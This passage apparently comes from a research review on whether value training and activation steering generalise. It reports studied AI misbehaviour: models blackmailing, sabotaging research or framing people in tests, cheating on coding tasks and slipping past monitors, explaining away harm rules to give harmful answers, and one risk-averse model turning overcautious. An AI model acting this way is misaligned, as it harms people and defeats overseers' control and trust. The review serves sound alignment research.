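In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in similar tests. The three scenarios gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took these actions 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new answers to the same kind of dilemma with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and act openly within society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but more of each new answer explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best version lowered the rate to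 about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

Three million tokens of a very different dataset did as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test. In this smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The assistant has no tools and faces no temptation itself.

Training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader, held-out automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had used the near-test dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. A weight edit to a fact can fail in much the same way,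 by correcting the model's answer to the direct question but not its answers about what follows from that fact.

Training on the advice worked mostly because of the last editing step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as before any training, so the subject of the conversations was not enough on its own. But the rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, and no version of the dataset kept the advice fixed while removing the reasons.

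De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a small experiment that comes closer to this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on everyday advice involving animals, such as how to deal with pests. In one version of the data, they kept the recommendations but replaced concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the original reasons expressed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the replacements. Imitation would partly predict this result, though, because the original answers expressed concern that the model could copy.

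#### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Some stories described a character's inner life, such as how it sets boundaries or handles self-criticism, so they could include reasons that ordinary conversations leave out.

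After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they had not fully adopted the values as their own. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. A model can therefore know a set of values well but apply them less when it is described differently. Facts about the Eiffel Tower don't usually have this problem, because it matters little who states them.

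### Training a character

Character training applies a constitution to an assistant's whole manner and outlook. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the method, which AI companies already used in private. They trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on each of 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. The method has three stages:

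1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. **Distillation.** A larger model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in view, and the model in training answers them without it. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to favour the larger model's answers over its own.
3. **Introspection.** The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, for example as an encyclopedia biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on all of this text.

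In the last stage, the model extends its constitution to details that nobody wrote down, and training reinforces these additions, so spillover is part of the method. This stage also makes the character more stable. In one test, the original assistant gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier tried to identify the trained persona from the continuation. For Llama 3.1, the classifier's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.79 after distillation alone and 0.95 after both distillation and introspection.

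To see how the rest of the character changed, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each model to choose one of two traits and answer in that character, without saying which it had chosen. Another model guessed the choice from the answer. From 25,000 of these pairwise choices, they calculated a rating for each of about 150 traits, as in chess. Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it was 0.87.

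Ratings for traits opposed to the constitution also fell, though the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. The loving persona, for instance, became less arrogant. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of the constitution and not just its wording. But the larger model's answers were presumably free of arrogance, so distillation could have trained arrogance away directly. The ratings are also relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise, although not necessarily the opposite ones.

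They report little effect on general ability, except under the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. Their results contain at least one other exception, since Qwen 2.5's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 55% to about 48% under both the loving persona and one devoted to human flourishing.

### Becoming risk-averse

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a trait with an exact definition. They wanted agents that would take a modest, reliable payment over a small chance of an enormous gain, since such agents might accept a deal with people instead of gambling on a rebellion. Their constitutions define the value of $x$ dollars as

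$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}.$$

The sure amount worth as much as a gamble $X$ is then $-100 \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-0.01X}]$. A 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38, so the agent should take a sure $40 instead. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the agent should choose the gamble over a sure $5. The target is a particular degree of caution, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or not cautious enough.

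They compared 12 constitutions in four models. Half described an identity, in statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The other half described procedures, in statements beginning with phrases such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The trained copy answered open-ended questions without the constitution, and training moved its predictions towards the teacher's. None of the questions used the test's format, a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

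The table shows how often each model chose the option that fits the formula over a riskier one, averaged over three sets of questions with increasing stakes.

| Model | Before training | After procedures | After identity statements | Constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 47% | 51% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 30% | 34% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 74% | 80% | 86% |
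| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 57% | 80% | 87% |

Identity statements worked better than procedures in every model. The difference between the Qwen and Gemma families was larger than the difference between identity statements and procedures, and nobody has explained it. All four models could play the character when the constitution was in the prompt, so the difference between families arose in training. The larger Gemma model had barely changed after 2 million tokens of training and made most of its gains after 4 million, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the effect.

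A single benchmark was also a misleading measure of how far the trait had spread. On four tests that changed the format, for example by having the model divide a budget or act through a tool, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Versions trained on example answers in the benchmark's own format did so only 46% to 57% of the time. In the Gemma models, however, the best example-trained versions did at least as well as the character-trained ones.

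Stronger spread was not always better. The Gemma-4-31B version with the highest score in the main test was too cautious on every question designed to check how risk-averse it was, and it put nothing into favourable gambles. Its constitution says it should accept good bets, so the model had learned a cruder trait than the one described there.

In Gemma-4-31B, the constitution's wording seemed to limit which subjects the trait spread to. Cautious choices about computing time rose from 23% to 55% on average, but they hardly rose for saving lives (15% to 16%) or for a user's money (21% to 25%). This fits a constitution about resources under the model's own control. The same wording did not set the same limit in the smaller Gemma model, which also became much more cautious with a user's money (23% to 46%).

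#### An unplanned taste for immediate rewards

Training for risk aversion also made all four models more likely to favour an immediate reward over a better one later, which Dhoot and colleagues had not intended. Their controls include models trained the same way on an unrelated persona, which helps to distinguish this effect from drift.

| Model | Before training | After risk-aversion training | After an unrelated persona |
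|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

In the Qwen models, the unrelated persona produced about half of the increase, which suggests a good part of it was drift. In the Gemma models, it produced little or none. This persona isn't a perfectly neutral control, because it also made the models favor wealth much more.

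The rest may follow from the trait. Under the formula, $1,000 is worth hardly more than $500, so even slight impatience could justify taking the smaller sum now. Even so, a developer who wanted agents to be careful about gambles but still patient would count this as leakage.

### Rewarding the opposite behaviour

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it values. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and so pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

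Even harmless training on other subjects can weaken taught values. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two Qwen3-32B models released by Li and colleagues on generic questions with answers written by Qwen itself. At its worst point, the model fine-tuned only on spec-following answers had lost 88% of its improvement on the email test, compared with 39% for the model first trained on documents about the spec. Each figure comes from one run.

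In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the effects of documents were less lasting. Researchers trained one model on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that make good choices, and another on similar texts about AIs that make bad ones. After training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two still differed on questions close to the documents. On tests of acting through tools, both behaved about as well as a model trained on neither set. But the researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so neither model was also trained on examples of good behaviour.

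Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made the test harder by rewarding models for breaking rules they had been taught. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss a constitution of five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, be pro-American and prefer certain cheeses. They then applied one of two opposing rewards.

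One reward was for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. In the original model, the share of these requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. In the character-trained models, it rose to only 60% in that time, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model had become. Models trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself can't explain the delay.

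Character training taught the models rules but did not stop the models from breaking them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models wrote in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers.

The other reward came from coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on these tasks, and automated monitors caught fewer of their cheats on one of the two coding tests. But on simple writing tasks unlike the rewarded ones, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the reward for harmful answers, they hardly lied more than before, while the original model lied more. The opposing rewards therefore overrode the trained character mainly in the kind of situation where they applied, and weakened it less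 elsewhere.

### Do reasons generalise better than rules?

Khursheed and colleagues tested this claim directly with three versions of their constitution. One stated the rules alone, another said that they bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other four rules from the pro-American one. When asked, the models cited the reasons they had learned. Yet after being rewarded for harmful answers, models trained on all three versions gave such answers at similar rates and explained away the rule against harm about equally often. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating only in models trained on the second and third versions, and these models then cheated at similar rates.

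This seems to contradict the sharp drop in policy misuse that Li and colleagues found, but the two experiments tested reasons under different conditions. Li and colleagues tested models that nobody had rewarded for breaking the rules. A reason might help a model interpret a rule correctly but fail to stop it from misinterpreting the rule when it is rewarded for doing so. The reasons also differed in quality. In the third constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which gives it little reason to refuse a harmful request that would never become public. Khursheed and colleagues also trained on each constitution only once, using a single model, so they could have missed a modest difference.

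Another of their results suggests that models may not use a reason as a premise. Further training often weakened the pro-American preference, but the preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. If a model had derived its cheese preference from its pro-American preference, both should have weakened. It may instead have learned the two preferences separately, along with a statement that one explains the other.

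"Reason" can also mean several things in this claim. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. With examples alone, it boxed 10% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training answer also began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 95%. That sentence states a policy without justifying it. A neutral sentence that described the question as one of a larger set still raised the rate to 63%, which the researchers cannot explain. An experiment that adds reasons to training answers therefore needs a control that adds other text. The identity statements in the risk-aversion experiment aren't justifications either, though they spread better than procedures. That difference fits the persona account, since "I am risk-averse" describes a character, while a procedure describes what to do in one kind of situation.

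Values can also spread without written reasons. Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad improvements by rewarding good traits, and these improvements held up under adversarial pressure.

Baines and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on description. In their main experiment, a model assigns trading crews to jobs. They first used documents to teach it either to maximise profit or to follow a charter that favours qualified crews with less recent work. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. After they changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

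This is less surprising than the number of examples suggests, because the other 8,028 examples fit both aims. Only the 164 distinguished the two aims, and all of them favored profit. Still, 190 million tokens of documents did not outweigh them. Real training data probably contains many such accidental hints, which a developer may not notice.

In a further experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the seven charter clauses that could decide a choice. On the other two, reading about the charter raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples. However, this experiment tests rules more than reasons. In the documents, the clerk's defining aim is to follow the charter exactly, and nobody could work out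 a missing clause, such as a limit of three jobs a week, from that aim.

Baines and colleagues ran a similar experiment with programming rules rather than values. They wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language, and then fine-tuned models on code that used four of its eight unusual rules. With the largest set of documents, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. Programming conventions aren't quite facts about the world, but they aren't moral either, so the difficulty of carrying over rules that the examples leave out isn't limited to norms.

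## Steering vectors and their side effects

A steering vector pushes a model's activations in one direction while the model runs. It can't give the model reasons to be honest, as a constitution can, but it needs no training, so researchers can try many vectors at many strengths. One study of steering's side effects covers 67 behaviours, compared with the 24 traits in Hunter and colleagues' study of training.

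### Extracting and applying a vector

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, extract each vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair, $x_p^+$, brings out a behaviour and the other, $x_p^-$, suppresses it. The researchers record the activation $h_\ell$ at the last token of each prompt, in a layer $\ell$ near the middle of the model. They average the differences over the $N$ pairs and rescale the result to length 1:

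$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \big(h_\ell(x_p^+) - h_\ell(x_p^-)\big), \qquad v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}.$$

Averaging over the pairs mostly cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps differences that recur in every pair, even those unrelated to the behaviour. If all the prompts that call for concern about fairness also call for an opinion, the steering vector will partly be a vector for having opinions.

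To steer the model, they add the vector to the activations at every token of the prompt and the answer:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha\,\bar n_\ell\, v.$$

Here $\bar n_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation in that layer, so $\alpha = 0.05$ adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation. The choice of layer also matters, as it did when Mukherjee and colleagues steered models towards unsafe advice.

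Persona vectors apply this method to character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used the same method for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The vector is the difference between the average layer 15 activations for the two sets of prompts.

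Chen, Arditi and colleagues also use the vectors to flag training data before training. They measure how far a dataset's answers point along a trait's vector, and compare this with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers point much further along the sycophancy vector, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. But the method can miss differences that matter, as it did with the false-fact datasets of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues.

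Steering works better for dispositions than for roles that depend on knowledge. Bas and Novak had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the target behaviour, and compared steering with a prompt that assigned the role.

| Target | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
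| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The same model did well when prompted to be a public figure, so it had the knowledge it needed. A single direction, averaged over many questions, apparently can't elicit the particular facts needed to answer a question as Marie Curie. This isn't quite a comparison of norms with facts, because playing Curie also takes a manner of speaking, and none of the vectors was meant to change a fact. Steering also made the answers less relevant to the question. The judge scored their relevance at 44.0 on average, compared with about 80 for prompted answers.

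### One push, 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues built a cross-effect matrix for each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each matrix has a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. The behaviours come from seven areas of an assistant's work, including coding, tutoring and safety. Some are norms, such as strictness in refusing borderline requests, but many are working habits, such as using analogies. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and the researchers included rows only for those.

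To estimate a cell, the researchers steered behaviour $i$ at five strengths on 96 prompts, and sampled four answers each time. A judge model scored every answer for behaviour $j$, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. The cell is the average slope of these lines:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_p b_{ijp}, \qquad b_{ijp} = \frac{\sum_k a_k m_k}{\sum_k a_k^2}.$$

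Here $a_k$ is the $k$-th strength minus the average of the five, and $m_k$ is the average score for behaviour $j$ across the four answers to prompt $p$ at that strength. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range of strengths gives the change in points. For example, if a score for caution rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.5 as $\alpha$ goes from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope is 5 and the change is 0.5 points. The researchers count a pair as coupled if the slope is unlikely to be due to chance, after allowing for the thousands of pairs they tested.

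Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs were coupled, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median change among coupled pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at several times the usual strength. Relative to steering's typical side effects, this drift seems much smaller than the drift from training on neutral data in one of Hunter and colleagues' models. But a random direction is a weak control. A vector extracted from pairs of prompts that differ in something irrelevant would be a closer match for neutral training data.

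A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, taking initiative, giving examples and explaining step by step all increase together while terse answers become rarer, or the reverse. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative by 1.09 points. Differences in answer length, which could affect several behaviours at once, explain at most 19% of the variance in the couplings. In unsteered answers, the largest shared pattern accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so the judge isn't simply scoring these behaviours as one thing.

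The pattern describes the strongest effects better than typical ones. In roughly half of the coupled pairs, it accounted for less than half of the effect. For safety behaviours, it accounted for a large part of the couplings in Qwen, but most of the couplings in the Gemma models lay outside it.

How far a behaviour moves depends more on the behaviour than on the steering vector. The behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the vector alone explains 5% to 15%. Some behaviours are therefore easy to disturb, whatever the developer is trying to change.

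All these scores come from one judge model. Its scores closely matched a second model's, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, the researcher's ratings met the study's own standard for agreement with the judge on only four.

### Effects with opposite signs

In pairs of behaviours, the steering vector for each behaviour often changes the other one too. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where this happens, the two effects have opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

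No measure of similarity between vectors can predict both of these effects. The similarity of $v_i$ to $v_j$ equals the similarity of $v_j$ to $v_i$, so the prediction is the same in both directions.

Even with this limit, a perfect symmetric measure would get between 87% and 91% of the signs right, because it would get one sign right in each opposite-signed pair and both right in every other pair. Real measures fall well short of this, so opposite signs are only part of the problem. When Ong and colleagues tested them on behaviours left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the couplings, and its best variant explained 23%.

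The effect of steering towards behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ may differ from the reverse effect for much the same reason as in fine-tuning on written examples, where Hunter and colleagues also found only weak symmetry. For a small push, the effect of $i$ on $j$ is roughly proportional to $v_i \cdot \nabla s_j$ and the effect of $j$ on $i$ to $v_j \cdot \nabla s_i$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the behaviours' scores. The vector $v_i$ represents how activations differ when a prompt calls for behaviour $i$, which need not match the changes in activations that would raise $s_i$.

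A common safety check before using a steering vector is to measure its cosine similarity to the direction for refusing requests and treat a low value as reassuring. In all three models, this similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals, so a low value is not evidence that the vector is safe.

### Forecasting without steering

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that doesn't assume symmetry. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for a full matrix. The procedure has three steps:

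1. Fit a linear map $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers after the steered layer from the activation at the steered layer.
2. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Carry the steering vector through the map and measure how far the result points along the probe:

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

This formula uses a steering vector for behaviour $i$ and a probe for behaviour $j$, so swapping the two behaviours can change the result, including its sign. The formula also works when nobody can steer behaviour $j$, since the probe only has to detect it in ordinary text.

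The researchers flagged the tenth of the effects that the map predicted would be largest. The map predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of these cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity predicted the direction correctly for 66% to 75% of the effects flagged using it, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Similarity is therefore a better guide to the direction of large effects than the argument about opposite signs suggests.

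The map has a clearer advantage in ranking a vector's side effects from the largest increase to the largest decrease. Its rank correlation with the measured order was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Both are well below the limit of about 0.8 to 0.9 set by the reliability of the measurements. For a new vector, copying the side effects of the most similar behaviour already in the matrix gave a correlation of 0.47 to 0.52, so this is the better method for a developer who has a matrix.

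Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations, the forecasts improved noticeably for only one model. A probe trained on ordinary text may detect a behaviour from signs that steering doesn't change.

### Subtracting the overlap between values

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) try to remove side effects with a method that relies on similarity between vectors. They steer answers to climate questions towards four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activations under a prompt that gives it a persona with that value and its activations under a neutral prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors overlap heavily, with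 cosine similarities from 0.54 to 0.87.

The Gram matrix $G$ lists these overlaps, $G_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$, where $d_i$ is the unit vector for value $i$. A user states how much emphasis to put on each value in a list of weights $w$. Adding the vectors with these weights moves the activation along $d_j$ by $(Gw)_j$. Take two values with an overlap of 0.7 and a user who wants only the first, so that $w = (1, 0)$:

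$$Gw = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The push towards the first value also moves the activation 0.7 along the second, which Pan and colleagues call geometric leakage. Their correction multiplies the weights by the inverse of $G$ before adding the vectors:

$$\alpha = G^{-1}w = \frac{1}{1 - 0.7^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.7 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.96 \\ -1.37 \end{pmatrix}.$$

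The movement along the first vector is now $1.96 - 0.7 \times 1.37 \approx 1$, and along the second it is $0.7 \times 1.96 - 1.37 \approx 0$. The correction subtracts some of the second vector, which also reduces movement along the first, so it increases the first to compensate. The coefficients grow quickly with the overlap, and at an overlap of 0.87 they would be about 4.11 and −3.58.

Users who think two values belong together can give weight to both. The weights they choose therefore record which other values should change, but not why.

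#### A modest change in behaviour

To test the correction, the researchers steered towards one value at a time and had a judge model compare each steered answer with an unsteered one and pick the one that put more emphasis on a given value. Ties counted as half a win, so a 50% win rate for the steered answers means no change. The researchers then subtracted the average win rate for the other three values from the win rate for the target.

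| Llama 3.2 3B | Target value | Other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction raised the target by only 1.6 points. Most of the gain in the difference score came from the other values, which uncorrected steering had left close to 50% on average and the correction pushed well below that. A user who wanted the other values to stay the same would count this drop as a new side effect. Some of it may be unavoidable, because answers are limited to 256 tokens and more text about justice leaves less room for economics.

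Human annotators saw a somewhat different pattern in 240 of the comparisons. They chose the steered answer for the target value 15% of the time without the correction and 33% with it, while the rate for the other values barely changed (from 12% to 14%). These figures count ties as not choosing the steered answer, so they are not directly comparable with the judge's.

The gains were smaller in two other models, with the difference rising from 1.0 to 3.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.5 to 7.2 in Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting the 3B model to emphasise the value gave a difference of 16.9 points, which is not significantly better than corrected steering. Combining the prompt with corrected steering at half strength gave 27.7 points on a smaller set of questions.

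When the user asked for several values at once, the correction had no significant advantage overall. It did worse than uncorrected steering when the requested values were very similar. For social justice and duties to future generations, whose vectors overlap by 0.87, uncorrected steering scored 15.5 points and corrected steering scored 3.5.

### What the geometry captures

The correction uses only symmetric overlaps, which Ong and colleagues found to be poor predictors of side effects. The two results are compatible, partly because the tests were different. Pan and colleagues' correction needs the overlaps to help on average across four values, while a forecast of the whole matrix has to get thousands of separate effects right. A measure that explains a fifth of the variance can be useful for the correction but too weak for the forecast.

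The overlaps may also come mainly from one component that all the vectors share. In the 3B model, a single direction accounts for about three quarters of the variance among the four value vectors, and each vector contributes to it about equally. Pan and colleagues interpret this direction as a general tendency to be opinionated, and their correction largely subtracts it. The larger study somewhat supports this reading. In each of its models, the best similarity measure explained between 19% and 23% of the variance, but only about 3% or less once the researchers removed the component common to all the vectors. In Gemma-3-12B, however, plain cosine similarity predicted better without the common component.

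The correction stops the push from moving activations along the second steering vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the second behaviour stays the same, because that behaviour may also respond to other directions. Pan and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes that best detect a value were almost perpendicular to the vectors that steer towards it, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09.

Two of their other results suggest that overlap isn't the main cause of poor selectivity. In the 3B model, the probe directions hardly overlapped, but when used as steering vectors without correction, they scored 5.8 points, about the same as the heavily overlapping vectors. The value vectors also overlapped less on medical ethics questions than on climate questions, yet the correction gained 11.7 points on medical ethics and 8.1 on climate. The medical ethics test had only 50 questions, however.

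A correction could instead use the measured effect of each vector on each behaviour, which would allow for opposite signs. Pan and colleagues derive such a correction, but their estimates of these effects were mostly noise, varying between questions by about 12 times their average. Reliable estimates seem possible with enough data. When Ong and colleagues built their matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. Neither paper tests a correction based on estimates that reliable.

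### Five traits and one agency axis

Vectors can also have almost no overlap and still cause much the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model towards five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, boldness in taking risks, and deference to the user. Instead of using average differences to get the vectors, Yap trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts, and converted each probe back into a direction in the model's activations.

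The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector reduced these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

All five vectors, including the one for deference, made the model less likely to ask the user. Yap concludes that they mostly move the model along a single agency axis, from consulting the user to acting alone. The vectors differed more in what the model did instead of asking. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, and with a stronger push along the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

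Yap's scoring of the traits makes the single axis look stronger than it is. Yap counted a scenario as autonomous if the model never asked the user and as deferential if it did, so the two scores are exact opposites. A model that stopped using tools would also count as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest measured effects on autonomy, but they mainly stopped the model from asking for help without getting it to do much else. The evidence is better for the autonomy, tool use and deference vectors, which also significantly increased the number of other tool calls.

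The largest cosine between any two of the five vectors was 0.086. At that overlap, applying the inverse of the Gram matrix would change the weights $(1, 0)$ only to about $(1.01, -0.09)$, so it would barely reduce the shared effect. Most of these vectors belong to different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret. But the two from the same layer, for tool use and risk, were also nearly perpendicular (−0.065), and both reduced questions to the user. Adding different vectors can apparently lead to the same decision later in the model, which we can't detect by comparing the original vectors.

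### Same target, different side effects

The side effects of steering also depend on how researchers construct and apply the vector. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five methods in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, make up fewer things or show less social bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets.

Two of the methods made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to state unsupported facts, by about the same amount. One uses the average difference between contrasting activations, and the other uses the direction along which those activations vary most. The average-difference method made the model worse at sticking to a text it had been given, while the other method made it better. The extraction method may not fully explain this difference, because the average-difference vector came from multiple-choice prompts and was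 added only at tokens after the instruction, while the other vector was added at every token. An experiment would have to apply both vectors in the same way to isolate the effect of extraction.

Side effects also depend on the model. Steering against made-up content moved political answers by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. Removing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26% in some cases but hardly changed them in others. Side effects measured in one model are therefore a poor basis for predicting those in another, even with the same target and method.

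On average, steering changed scores on reasoning tests by less than 2%, but it changed scores for moral and political judgement and for social behaviours such as sycophancy by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 and about 5% in the other models. This doesn't show that norms are more sensitive than facts. A model may strongly favour the right answer on a reasoning test, whereas a small change can switch its answer to an opinion question if it favours the options about equally. The measure also ignores direction, so it counts both improvements and declines in honesty as side effects.

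Siu and colleagues reduced the side effects by steering the model only on prompts that resembled the ones they wanted to change its response to. For refusals, this was as effective as steering on every prompt, and the side effects were almost as low as with a much more cautious setting. It worked less well for bias, because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary ones, so the method steered the model on both.

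## How to map the reach of a change in norms

Mapping an edit's reach requires a list of things to measure, the distance of each from the edited norm, a judgement of which ones should change, and a baseline for the changes any edit would cause. Most experiments have had only some of these. Hunter and colleagues measured 24 traits and trained neutral controls, but did not decide in advance which side effects were wanted. Huang and colleagues separated facts that should change from facts that should stay, and tried several distances. But they compared edited models only with the original, so their figures include any damage an irrelevant edit would also have done.

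A control model makes the baseline simple to apply. If $s_j$ is the score on item $j$, the change that belongs to the edit is

$$N_j = \big(s_j^{\text{edited}} - s_j^{\text{original}}\big) - \big(s_j^{\text{control}} - s_j^{\text{original}}\big) = s_j^{\text{edited}} - s_j^{\text{control}}.$$

If honesty falls by 12 points after an edit and by 7 points after equally long training on irrelevant text, the edit accounts for 5 points of the drop. A researcher can then plot $N_j$ against distance, with one curve for items that should change and another for items that should stay the same, but the main difficulty is choosing how to measure distance.

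### Distance by topic

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, draw this kind of curve for knowledge. They study unlearning, which is training that tries to remove knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge useful for making biological weapons. For a target topic $c$, they define the ripple effect at distance $x$ as the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance:

$$R_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{before}}(c') - A_{\text{after}}(c') \,\big|\, d(c, c') = x\big].$$

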